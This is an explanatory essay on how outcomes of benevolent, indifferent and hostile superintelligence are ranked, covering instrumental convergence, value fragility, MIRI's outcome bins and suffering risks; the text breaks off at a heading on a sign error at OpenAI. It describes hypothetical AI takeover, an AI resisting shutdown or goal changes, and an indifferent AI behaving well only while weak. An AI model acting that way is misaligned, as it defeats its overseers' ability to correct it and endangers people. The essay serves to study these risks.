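# Benevolent, indifferent and hostile superintelligence: the possible outcomes and how they are ranked

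## The three kinds of superintelligence and the end states they lead to

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about what would happen to people if one existed. It might care about them, be indifferent to them, or want to harm them. Even writers who expect the same outcome often disagree about how good or bad it would be, and about whether human extinction would be worse than, say, living for ever under a machine's rule.

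In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could do only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is not a single intellect that someone could have a conversation with. Some newer definitions are more demanding. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. Even such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, according to the report, because physics and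 the theory of computation limit what any intelligence can do.

### Three dispositions

A superintelligence is *benevolent* if it values the good of people, or of sentient beings generally, for its own sake. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a simple one, a machine whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt or free itself. A superintelligence is *indifferent* if its goals give no weight to people, for or against, so that any harm it does is a side effect of pursuing something else. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. A superintelligence is *hostile* if it wants people or other sentient beings to suffer or be destroyed, or uses their suffering as a means. A familiar example is Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator*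 films that sends killer robots after people.

"Wants" need not imply any feeling here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a procedure can rank actions and pick the best one without human-like motives, and can do great damage that way without hating anybody.

Indifference and hostility differ in the reason for the harm, whatever its size. An AI that deliberately kills everyone because they might switch it off is indifferent on these definitions, because it would have left people alone if they had posed no threat and occupied nothing useful. An AI that torments captives to extort something from a rival is hostile, even if it takes no satisfaction in it. Films tend to blur this distinction. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, lists *The Matrix* beside *Terminator* among stories of malevolent machines. But the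 machines in *The Matrix* farm human bodies for electricity, which is closer to the report's own example of indifference, that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon. According to the same report, nearly every careful writer on the subject locates the danger in indifference and regards spontaneous machine hatred as human psychology projected onto software. That is a judgement about how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and it doesn't address how bad one would be.

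### Where the comparison with a storm fails

In an interview with the journalist Ross Andersen for *Omens*, Bostrom suggested thinking of an AI as a force of nature, like a star system or a hurricane: "something strong, but indifferent". The comparison describes motive well, because a hurricane can flatten a town without any hostility. It also discourages people from imagining an AI as a cleverer version of themselves, with human empathy. Daniel Dewey, then Bostrom's colleague, gave Andersen a more everyday comparison, in which builders ignore the ant colonies on a building site.

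An agent with goals has a model of the world, predicts what people will do and chooses its actions accordingly. A hurricane does none of this, so when people board up their windows and publish evacuation routes, it will not change course to defeat them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would be trying, possibly with more intelligence than the people containing it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same point about oil spills.

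An indifferent superintelligence can behave well for as long as doing so serves its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It cooperates with people while that gets it more decimals, and stops as soon as it expects more decimals from a world without people. So a long record of good conduct may fit a benevolent machine and an indifferent one equally well, at least while the indifferent one is still weak enough to need people.

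### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine clever enough to outwit humanity could therefore care about nothing but pi, though this can seem absurd. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence were one axis of a graph and goals the other, there would be a possible agent at almost every point. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Perhaps that is irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire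 to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis also covers only which goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build in.

Not everyone accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts it with a Kantian tradition on which more rational beings better understand morality and are better able to act on it. Bostrom replies that even if some moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully. That seems right, but it only defends the possibility of such a machine and doesn't make one more probable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the probability, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower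 thesis than Bostrom's, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. For this section, it is enough that high intelligence alone does not rule out any of the three dispositions.

### Why different goals call for the same means

The companion thesis is instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is survival, since a robot that no longer exists cannot fetch the coffee, in an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Another is keeping one's present goals. If someone rewires a paperclip maximiser to minimise paperclips, there will be fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent it. Other such aims are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal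 may not stop a machine from acquiring resources. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, so long as it had nothing better to do. A benevolent machine also has reasons to pursue these aims, since it cannot look after anyone if it is switched off.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To show that convergence would end human control, one has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad finds no argument that does. The bank example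 is weaker when applied to an indifferent machine, which by definition has no concern for people to weigh against the gain. But Thorstad also doubts that training would produce goals so far from the intended ones, and notes that many of the known examples of unintended goals involve very simple systems.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend a core part of the thesis. To represent total ignorance of an agent's goals, he supposes that its utility function (the numbers that record how much it values each outcome) is drawn at random, and asks which options most such agents would prefer. He finds that power is a convergent goal in this sense, but that many pairs of options cannot be compared in power without knowing the agent's goals, which limits what the thesis predicts. The predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute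 or near-absolute power. This is relevant to the rankings because they concern worlds in which a superintelligence already has that much power.

### From disposition to end state

An end state is the lasting condition of the world after a superintelligence has gained decisive power. A superintelligence's disposition does not settle the end state. Benevolence may not lead to paradise, for example, or indifference to death. The four end states to consider are human extinction, survival without power (also called disempowerment), flourishing, and mass suffering. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's strict test for disempowerment, people must have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of getting it back, so depending on machines or losing control for a while does not count. Disempowered people might still be numerous and rich, so disempowerment can overlap with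 flourishing. It can also overlap with mass suffering.

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* supplies many of the examples in this debate. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's twelve futures, and a survey has asked people which they would prefer. In three of the futures, superintelligence never arrives: a surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), people return to a pre-technological life ("reversion"), or humanity destroys itself by other means ("self-destruction"). In two utopias, humans live peacefully with cyborgs and uploads (human minds running on computers). The libertarian utopia also contains superintelligences and relies on property rights, while the egalitarian one abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. In the "enslaved god" scenario, people confine the machine and use what it invents, for good or ill. The table covers the remaining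 six, along with some examples from outside Tegmark's list. Conn does not always specify the machine's disposition, so the placement of the zookeeper and the gatekeeper in the table is a matter of interpretation.

| Disposition | Extinction | Survival without power | Flourishing | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Descendants: AIs replace humans, who get a graceful exit and see the AIs as worthy heirs | Benevolent dictator: an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Protector god: a hidden AI maximises happiness and leaves people feeling in control | Near miss: an AI with mostly good values creates vast numbers of minds and fails to recognise their pain |
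| Indifferent | Conquerors: an AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | Zookeeper: an AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Gatekeeper: an AI acts only to prevent a second superintelligence; people may live well, but technology stands still | By-product: an AI runs simulations full of suffering minds because the results are useful |
| Hostile | Skynet, if it wins | Hostages: an AI keeps survivors so that it can threaten to hurt them | (none) | Torment: an AI keeps people alive in order to hurt them |

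One cell is empty almost by definition. People might do well next to a hostile machine they had managed to lock up, but that machine would not have decisive power.

An entry in the table means only that the combination is conceivable. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy all sentient life from Earth. If so, the other outcomes in that row are very unlikely. The benevolent row raises a different difficulty, because an AI can mean well towards people and still have a poor idea of what is good for them. Andersen describes an AI whose goal is to maximise human happiness, and which decides that the best method is a steady, non-lethal dose of heroin. That world could be classed as flourishing or as something much worse.

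### What a ranking needs

Where the heroin world belongs depends on a standard of value, a rule for what makes one world better than another. It may be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but it is a disaster if freedom or knowing what is going on matters too.

Two standards differ over whose wellbeing counts. On the total view, a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains, no matter whose it is. Creating a billion happy people therefore improves the world just as making a billion existing people happy would. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only because of how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. It is therefore no loss if happy people are never born, because there is nobody who misses out. Thorstad mentions this kind of view as one reason to deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe.

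A ranking also needs a zero point to separate outcomes that are better than nothing from those that are worse, and the natural choice is a universe without minds. On the total view, the zero point also determines whether adding more lives of the same quality is an improvement. Ten billion inmates in the zookeeper's zoo are better than one billion if their lives are slightly better than nothing. If their lives are slightly worse than nothing, the larger zoo is worse, and an empty universe would be better than either. Human extinction is not necessarily at zero. A universe of paperclips and unconscious machinery is, but one full of contented AI descendants would be above zero and one full of suffering simulations would be below it, if such minds count.

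Finally, a ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose someone ranks flourishing first, survival without power second and extinction last, and has to choose between guaranteed survival without power and a coin toss between flourishing and extinction. If extinction (with no minds left behind) is worth 0 and flourishing is worth 100, the coin toss is worth 50 on average. The coin toss is much the better choice if survival without power is worth 10, but the guarantee is better if it is worth 80, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. Such numbers assume a common scale, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that biological survival, the capacities of a civilisation and human agency need not share one. Anyone assigning the numbers first has to decide how to weigh control over the future against lives.

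## The common ranking: benevolent best, indifferent fatal, hostile worst

Work on AI risk usually assumes that a benevolent superintelligence would be by far the best outcome, that an indifferent one would kill everyone and leave little of worth behind, and that a hostile one would be even worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view, though not one everyone accepts, that outcomes are all-or-nothing and depend on alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that one prevailing approach to improving the future is to avoid futures worth roughly zero, among which he includes human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI.

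Benevolent superintelligence is ranked first because of what it could do for people. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence may be the last invention people ever need to make, and that it would quickly develop most of the technologies they can already foresee. These include an end to disease and ageing, self-copying space probes and the scanning of brains into computers. They also include weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, and a paperclip maximiser could use all of these technologies to make paperclips. Greater ability therefore widens the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which is why the ranking depends so heavily on the machine's goals.

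### A scale from utopia to dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, sorted possible futures into seven bins. They judge a future by what happens to the reachable universe, which is all the space humans could in principle get to before cosmic expansion or an alien civilisation's defended borders stopped them. The last two columns of the table give Soares's probabilities for a future in which humans never build a superintelligence. He stated these as odds, shown here as rounded percentages.

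| Bin | Definition | If aliens never interfere | If aliens may interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations, where people realise their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason | 68% | 15% |
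| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia | 1% | 3% |
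| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The empty universe marks the lower edge of both Meh bins, so it serves as the zero point. Extinction has no bin of its own, because the scale measures what happens across billions of galaxies afterwards, and the deaths themselves barely affect the rating. If an AI kills everyone and turns the galaxies into paperclips, the result is an Unconscious Meh. Soares still considers the loss of humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right, as he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

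A future also ranks higher on the scale if it has more contented people. Suppose an AI left ten billion contented people on Earth and made paperclips out of everything else. On the total view, that future would fall well short of Pretty Good, because the benchmark for Pretty Good is a future with people filling every reachable galaxy. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would rank it much higher.

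### Four hands on the universe

Soares uses the bins to compare four cases. He ranks highest the case where humans have a superintelligence and have solved every problem in aiming it at what they would ideally want. Second is the case where humans go on forever without one. In the third, a random alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence gets the reachable universe, and in the last, a misaligned AI that humans built gets it. He suspects that value drops by a large factor at each step. He warns that his probabilities are very rough, off the cuff, and not based on a model.

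One reader of the post pointed out that benevolent superintelligence ranks first almost by definition, since the result will be good if people have solved all the problems of aiming a machine at what is good. Bensinger replied that he would have been happy to skip the question, except that the answers might reveal differences in how people use words like "good". He expected more substantive disagreement about misaligned AI, since an AI can miss its makers' intentions by a little or by a lot.

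Soares ranks a future without superintelligence far below one with a benevolent superintelligence, partly because of aliens. Intelligent life on Earth seems to have appeared early in cosmic history, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible. We would expect this if life evolves easily and expansionist species soon occupy all the room, because a species that came late would find none left. Soares calls this weak-to-moderate evidence that humans will one day meet such a species, and he thinks people without superintelligence would lose to it. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. The last column of the table combines these three possibilities. Its two utopias add up to 18%, and about 16 of those points would come from the branch where humans keep control,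 so Soares evidently expects very little utopia from the other two.

Soares is much more hopeful about humans if nobody interferes. In the first column of percentages, he gives them about an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia, provided that groups can always leave a failing society and start again elsewhere. Yet he also guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future worse by orders of magnitude. Both can be true because Weak Utopia covers a very wide range, from the merely human civilisations in its definition up to 95% of everything that was possible. A future near the bottom of that range could be wonderful to live in and still miss most of what could have been. Soares expects such a shortfall because human minds, which hold fewer than ten items in working memory, would have to do slowly and badly what a superintelligence could do well.

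The ranking puts permanent abstention below success but well above failure, so it gives no reason to hurry, and a long delay that improves the chance of success could be very valuable. Soares sees no plausible way for humanity to abstain for ever. In the 2025 supplement, he and Yudkowsky want to stop the current race but still think humanity should build a superintelligence someday.

Soares is least sure about aliens, but his best guess is that a random alien species would make something a good deal better than an empty universe and much worse than what unaided humans would make. He thinks humans care about strangers because their ancestors depended on people outside their families and could not calculate the exact return on each favour, and because natural selection had too little time to narrow their sympathies again. Other species may have had a similar history. Shared values also carry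 a danger, since a species that cares about conscious experience can make it dreadful as well as delightful, but Soares thinks the overlap helps on balance.

A misaligned AI would have no such history. Developers reward it for succeeding at tasks they have chosen, and Soares expects the resulting goals to resemble human values much less than an alien's would. He prefers a version of the familiar paperclip example that doesn't involve a paperclip factory. In it, training leaves an AI with a goal that descends from something like a counter of reward signals on a chip. The arrangement of matter that satisfies this goal with the fewest resources happens to be a tiny molecule shaped a bit like a paperclip, so the AI fills the galaxies with those molecules.

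According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods is human extinction. One critic, replying to Soares's later post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, agrees with its title but disputes that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. The critic estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

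A hostile superintelligence is the worst outcome in this ranking, but it is not the one that most worries Soares, because he considers it very unlikely. Strong Dystopia would require something that aims at the opposite of what people value, and he gives that a probability of less than half a percent in all four cases. He thinks even aliens whose rule would be worse than an empty universe would produce an outcome far less bad than Strong Dystopia.

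### Why worthless and not just different

People who first hear this ranking often ask why a universe run by an AI with strange goals would be worthless, rather than full of things that humans would not choose but could still admire. The answer depends on two claims about human values. The first is that they are complex, meaning that no short set of rules captures them. *Complexity of value* defines this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The second is that value is fragile, so that losing even a small part of those rules could lead to results most people would find unacceptable, much as dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the friend.

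In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky supports the second claim with three imaginary minds, each with nearly all of human value but missing one piece. One has no equivalent of boredom, so it replays a single perfect experience forever. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third wants and makes real discoveries but gives no weight to experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure the third is possible.

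Yudkowsky argues that high intelligence would not by itself make a machine tire of repetition. A machine pursuing a goal has reason to explore only until further searching is no longer worth the effort. After that, it does best by repeating the best option it has found. Humans keep wanting novelty because evolution turned a useful habit of exploring into a desire for new things for their own sake. An AI without that desire would not regard repetition as a mistake, and would have no reason to rewrite its goals to include the desire.

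This reply works best for a single machine with no rivals. Where many minds compete in a changing world, one that stops exploring may lose to one that keeps learning. Something similar seems to hold among animals, since parrots and dogs, which depend heavily on learning, suffer from boredom, while spiders apparently do not. But competition would also have to favour sympathy and happiness, and it is much less obvious that it would, so it may preserve only boredom.

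The three minds show that some omissions would be ruinous, not that all would be, and Yudkowsky himself says that only some would. The conclusion is so bleak for AI because a misaligned machine is expected to lack most of human value, including any interest in consciousness. In *Losing the Future*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would play no better if it felt pleasure and pain, and guess that planning in general works as well without experience. If so, an AI would fill the galaxies with conscious minds only if it wanted them for their own sake. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness significantly below 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experience lower still. They say that they are guessing and that training might happen to produce such a preference.

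Soares was more confident in 2022: he was about 90% sure that, out of hundreds of superintelligent AIs with unrelated designs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He describes a time machine that performs random actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. It would bring about paperclip factories, and defences for them, without thinking. The example shows that something can steer the world very effectively without experiencing anything, but we can infer little from it about machines that reason and keep track of their own reasoning. Soares acknowledges that he has not set out the theory of consciousness behind his estimate. He also grants that if consciousness turns out to be common among AIs, a misaligned one might produce good outcomes more often.

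Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies full of the smallest brains that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They say this would probably be "an incomprehensible tragedy" relative to the more varied future that could have been. But a future can be a tiny fraction as good as the best one and still be much better than nothing. According to Yudkowsky's essay, a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would hold "almost nothing of worth". Yet Soares expects most alien futures to look pretty good or meh, though aliens would inherit nothing from humans. These views are consistent only if "almost nothing" means a small share of what was possible. The fragility of human values is therefore not enough to show that a misaligned AI's universe would have close to zero value. That conclusion also requires assuming that almost nothing in that universe has any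 worth of its own, which for Yudkowsky and Soares depends largely on its having few or no conscious minds.

### Whose values set the scale

Yudkowsky and Soares use "valuable" in a broad, cosmopolitan sense that includes strange alien civilisations. This is their reply to the objection that it is provincial to judge the whole universe by human standards. Most possible minds do not share this tolerance. If people give absolute power to a mind without it, that mind may prevent any other kind of civilisation from existing, so a tolerant person has reason not to hand over that power.

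Complex goals can also lead to a future without value. In a parable by Soares, an engineer takes comfort in the thought that an AI's goals will at least be complex. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, all different, that nobody is there to watch. Yudkowsky points out that the wish for a varied universe is itself a human value, so giving up human standards would mean giving up that wish too. People can value things beyond humanity and still be acting on a human value, just as a citizen who sincerely rejects nationalism is still acting on a personal conviction.

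That leaves the question of which human values to use. One reader started assigning his own probabilities to the seven bins but gave up because the post never defined "value". He complained that if the answers depend partly on whose values people use, the exercise combines two questions. Bensinger told him to use his own idea of what makes an outcome better or worse. Bensinger himself favours coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. The process would start from all humans, weighted equally. Bensinger predicted that applying it to his brain alone would lead to the same result, partly because he would want everyone else's wishes included, and also because the universe holds so much that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost at once, leaving the rest for others.

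This is a good answer to people who disagree about who should get what, because with billions of galaxies available almost everyone could have what they want for their own lives. It is less convincing when people disagree about what the galaxies should be used for. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would put the universe of tiny happy brains in Strong Utopia, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not. Both sides could agree exactly on what the AI will do and still give different probabilities for every bin, which was the reader's complaint. More knowledge and longer reflection might bring them together, as Bensinger predicts, but nobody has a way to test that yet.

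The fragility of value makes the disagreement more serious. Carlsmith takes up the economist Robin Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values that will steer the future. He rejects parts of the charge but thinks it points to a real discomfort. That discomfort should deepen if leaving out one value can ruin everything, because people then have reason to fear each other's values as well as a machine's, unless Bensinger is right that careful reflection would lead them all to the same values.

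## The ranking that puts suffering first

The common ranking places a hostile superintelligence last, but this outcome gets little attention because Soares and others consider it very unlikely. A smaller group of researchers thinks this leaves out much of the danger. They believe a future can be far worse than human extinction without anyone having wanted it, and that avoiding such futures should come before pursuing utopia. Several of them have worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group formerly called the Foundational Research Institute.

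*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk, short for suffering risk, as one that would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than there has been on Earth so far. It cites estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in misery, their suffering would far exceed that caused by all the atrocities and diseases of history. An empty universe would contain nothing good, but other futures could be much worse, so it comes somewhere in the middle of this ranking.

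### Fates worse than extinction

Bostrom sorted risks on a grid by how many people they affect and how badly. A single death and the extinction of humanity both count as "terminal". The grid also allows for a "hellish" severity, but Bostrom placed no concrete outcomes there. Sotala and Gloor suggest long torture followed by death for one person, and for a civilisation, survival in conditions where most people suffer enormously for most of their lives. As evidence that a life can be worse than death, they cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, a majority of whom said that being incontinent, living on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Because those patients were making predictions, Sotala and Gloor also mention people who choose euthanasia where it is legal.

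It is harder to say whether a whole future is worse than extinction, because it may contain happy lives too. Sotala and Gloor count a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and a life never lived as 0, and they distinguish three outcomes. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers terribly at some time, and the population is so large that this suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some time, though happier generations may follow. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across the whole of history. Only a pan-generational outcome is certain to score below an empty universe.

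An example in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) brings out how much depends on ethics. Suppose a future holds 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The event counts as an s-risk, yet there are still ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one. Classical utilitarians, who think a given amount of happiness is exactly as good as the same amount of suffering is bad, would call this one of the best futures imaginable. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would worry more about the unhappy minority. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. If the 10^25 are living in torment, these people would prefer extinction. People who take a person-affecting view but still think it bad to create someone miserable would say that the happy majority does nothing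 to offset the rest. (A few go further and think non-existence better than any life, but the ranking does not depend on that.)

Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. The claim about severity is hard to dispute if misery would outweigh happiness for all time. For any other future, it depends partly on how much weight suffering should get.

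### By accident, on purpose and in nature

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts s-risks by their source. An *incidental* s-risk is a side effect. A civilisation might run its economy on digital minds that suffer while they work, much as slaveholders who mostly wanted cheap labour gave no moral consideration to the people they enslaved. An *agential* s-risk is one that somebody causes on purpose. A dictator might punish enemies for ever, or an AI might torment minds to make a rival give in. A *natural* s-risk arises without any agent causing it. Animals on distant planets may be starving and eating one another, and a civilisation able to help them might prefer to leave nature alone.

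Agential s-risks are hostile by definition, but the definition leaves open how likely deliberate cruelty is. An indifferent AI is enough to cause incidental s-risks, as is a benevolent one that cares only about humans. Natural s-risks would exist without any AI, and a benevolent superintelligence might be the only thing that could end them. That is why Sotala and Gloor call superintelligence a possible cure as well as a cause. It could also prevent people from harming each other, for example by stopping an economic race in which miserable uploads outcompete contented ones, or games in which players hurt conscious characters for fun.

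Their case against an indifferent superintelligence begins with *suffering subroutines*. Pain evolved to guide behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might therefore give its robots or software agents the capacity for pain, if that made them work best. It might have less use for their happiness. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that fear and disgust prompt specific reactions, while joy encourages play, which builds an individual's own skills and friendships. If a superintelligence needed obedient workers, it might find the reactions useful but not the friendships, and could create a population that suffers and is almost never happy.

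*Mind crime* is Bostrom's term for mistreating conscious minds inside a computer. A superintelligence could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them to learn about human psychology, and then delete them. It could also rerun the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens. A paperclip maximiser could have reasons to do either, since human psychology and aliens may both affect how many paperclips it can make.

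Benevolent machines could cause suffering in the same ways. One that cared only about humans could ignore the pain of everything else it created. Another might give each living person a galaxy to govern without any rules, and some of those people would be cruel. A third might be a strict classical utilitarian that accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It would send colonising robots that suffer if they were ready sooner than robots that do not.

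This part of the case conflicts with the common ranking over whether an indifferent AI's workers and subroutines would suffer. Soares and Yudkowsky guess that planning works as well without conscious experience. If they are right, the workers in a paperclip universe feel nothing and suffering subroutines are rare. Sotala and Gloor accept that the answer depends on what suffering requires. The simpler the processes that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI will create by accident. Mind crime is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a faithful simulation of a person might be conscious even if the machine running it is not.

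### How likely is it?

Sotala and Gloor describe several routes to astronomical suffering without estimating the probability of any of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that because the routes are alternatives, at least one may be fairly likely even if each is improbable. The arithmetic is sound for independent routes. If ten each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would occur would be about 40%. But these routes are not independent, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. If there is only a 10% chance that such minds are possible, the chance that any of the routes requiring them occurs is at most 10%.

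The Center on Long-Term Risk's introductory talk *S-risks* (2017) argues that anyone who takes extinction by AI seriously has already accepted most of what an s-risk requires. Both require a superintelligence with the wrong goals. An s-risk also requires artificial sentience, which most contemporary philosophies of mind allow in principle. The talk concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than AI-related extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala reports that some of his colleagues think extreme suffering may be even more probable than extinction, though this depends on many assumptions. DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These positions are compatible if moderately bad outcomes are common and the very worst are rare, but they also suggest that there is little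 evidence for any estimate.

Indifferent processes might create pleasure by accident too. The economist and philosopher Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor discuss, supposes that some civilisations make matter that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others make matter that yields as much pain. Even a slight tendency towards kindness would then make happiness outweigh suffering overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering on average, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. It objects only to very lopsided estimates, such as the million-to-one ratio some prominent effective altruists had given. It also notes that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely, extremely happy futures, so the typical future could be much less happy than the average.

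### The near-miss argument

The danger described so far comes from machines that do not care who suffers. Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on his website Reducing Suffering, describes a danger that is more awkward for people trying to build a benevolent machine. A near miss is an attempt that gets most human values right but one crucial thing wrong.

The argument starts from the paperclip maximiser, which creates minds only where they help it make more paperclips. The paperclips themselves feel nothing. If its designers move its goals close to human values, it will create a great many minds, because people value minds, and they will be of the kinds that people sympathise with. To look after them, it needs an internal account of what makes their lives go well or badly, and a mistake in that account can affect every mind it creates. The paperclip maximiser has no such account, and it has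 no reason to cause suffering unless suffering is useful to it.

Tomasik gives two examples. In the first, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or worse. In the second, an AI is supposed to maximise *V*, a perfect representation of human values, but a fault reverses the sign, so it maximises −*V* and seeks out whatever people would most hate. The second outcome is far worse because the AI is aiming at suffering instead of causing it by mistake. It also gets worse the better the designers have taught the AI what matters, since an AI that has learned that insects matter will torment insects as well.

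Errors of this type also happen in ordinary life. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. The man who replied called it "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. His reply was correct except for two missing letters, and it did a great deal of harm that gibberish would not have done.

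Near-miss risk therefore rises and then falls as alignment improves. The risk is close to zero if no one tries to give an AI human values, and zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between. More work on alignment makes a near miss less likely if humanity is already past the peak, and more likely if it is not. Someone who cares most about suffering and thinks we have not yet reached the peak could reasonably rank a failed attempt at benevolence below indifference.

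Tomasik adds an argument that a sign error could increase suffering far more than success could reduce it. If a typical future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, teaching an AI to minimise suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a sign error could produce the whole amount. Teaching it that goal would then do more harm than good if the chance of a sign error were above one in a million. The same error is much less of a concern for someone who wants more of a rare thing, such as happiness, because there would be little of it to lose. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not endorse its conclusion.

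He is also unsure that near misses are worse overall than paperclip maximisers. The AI that builds depressed minds may still have learned that nobody should be eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to spare the animals in its simulations from this. Other near misses might misunderstand consciousness and create very few conscious minds. He worries most about the small group of failures that resemble a sign error, which may be so terrible that they dominate the comparison even if they are very unlikely. So the near-miss argument is a good reason to fear certain mistakes, but a much weaker reason to prefer indifference to every imperfect attempt at benevolence.

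### A sign error at OpenAI

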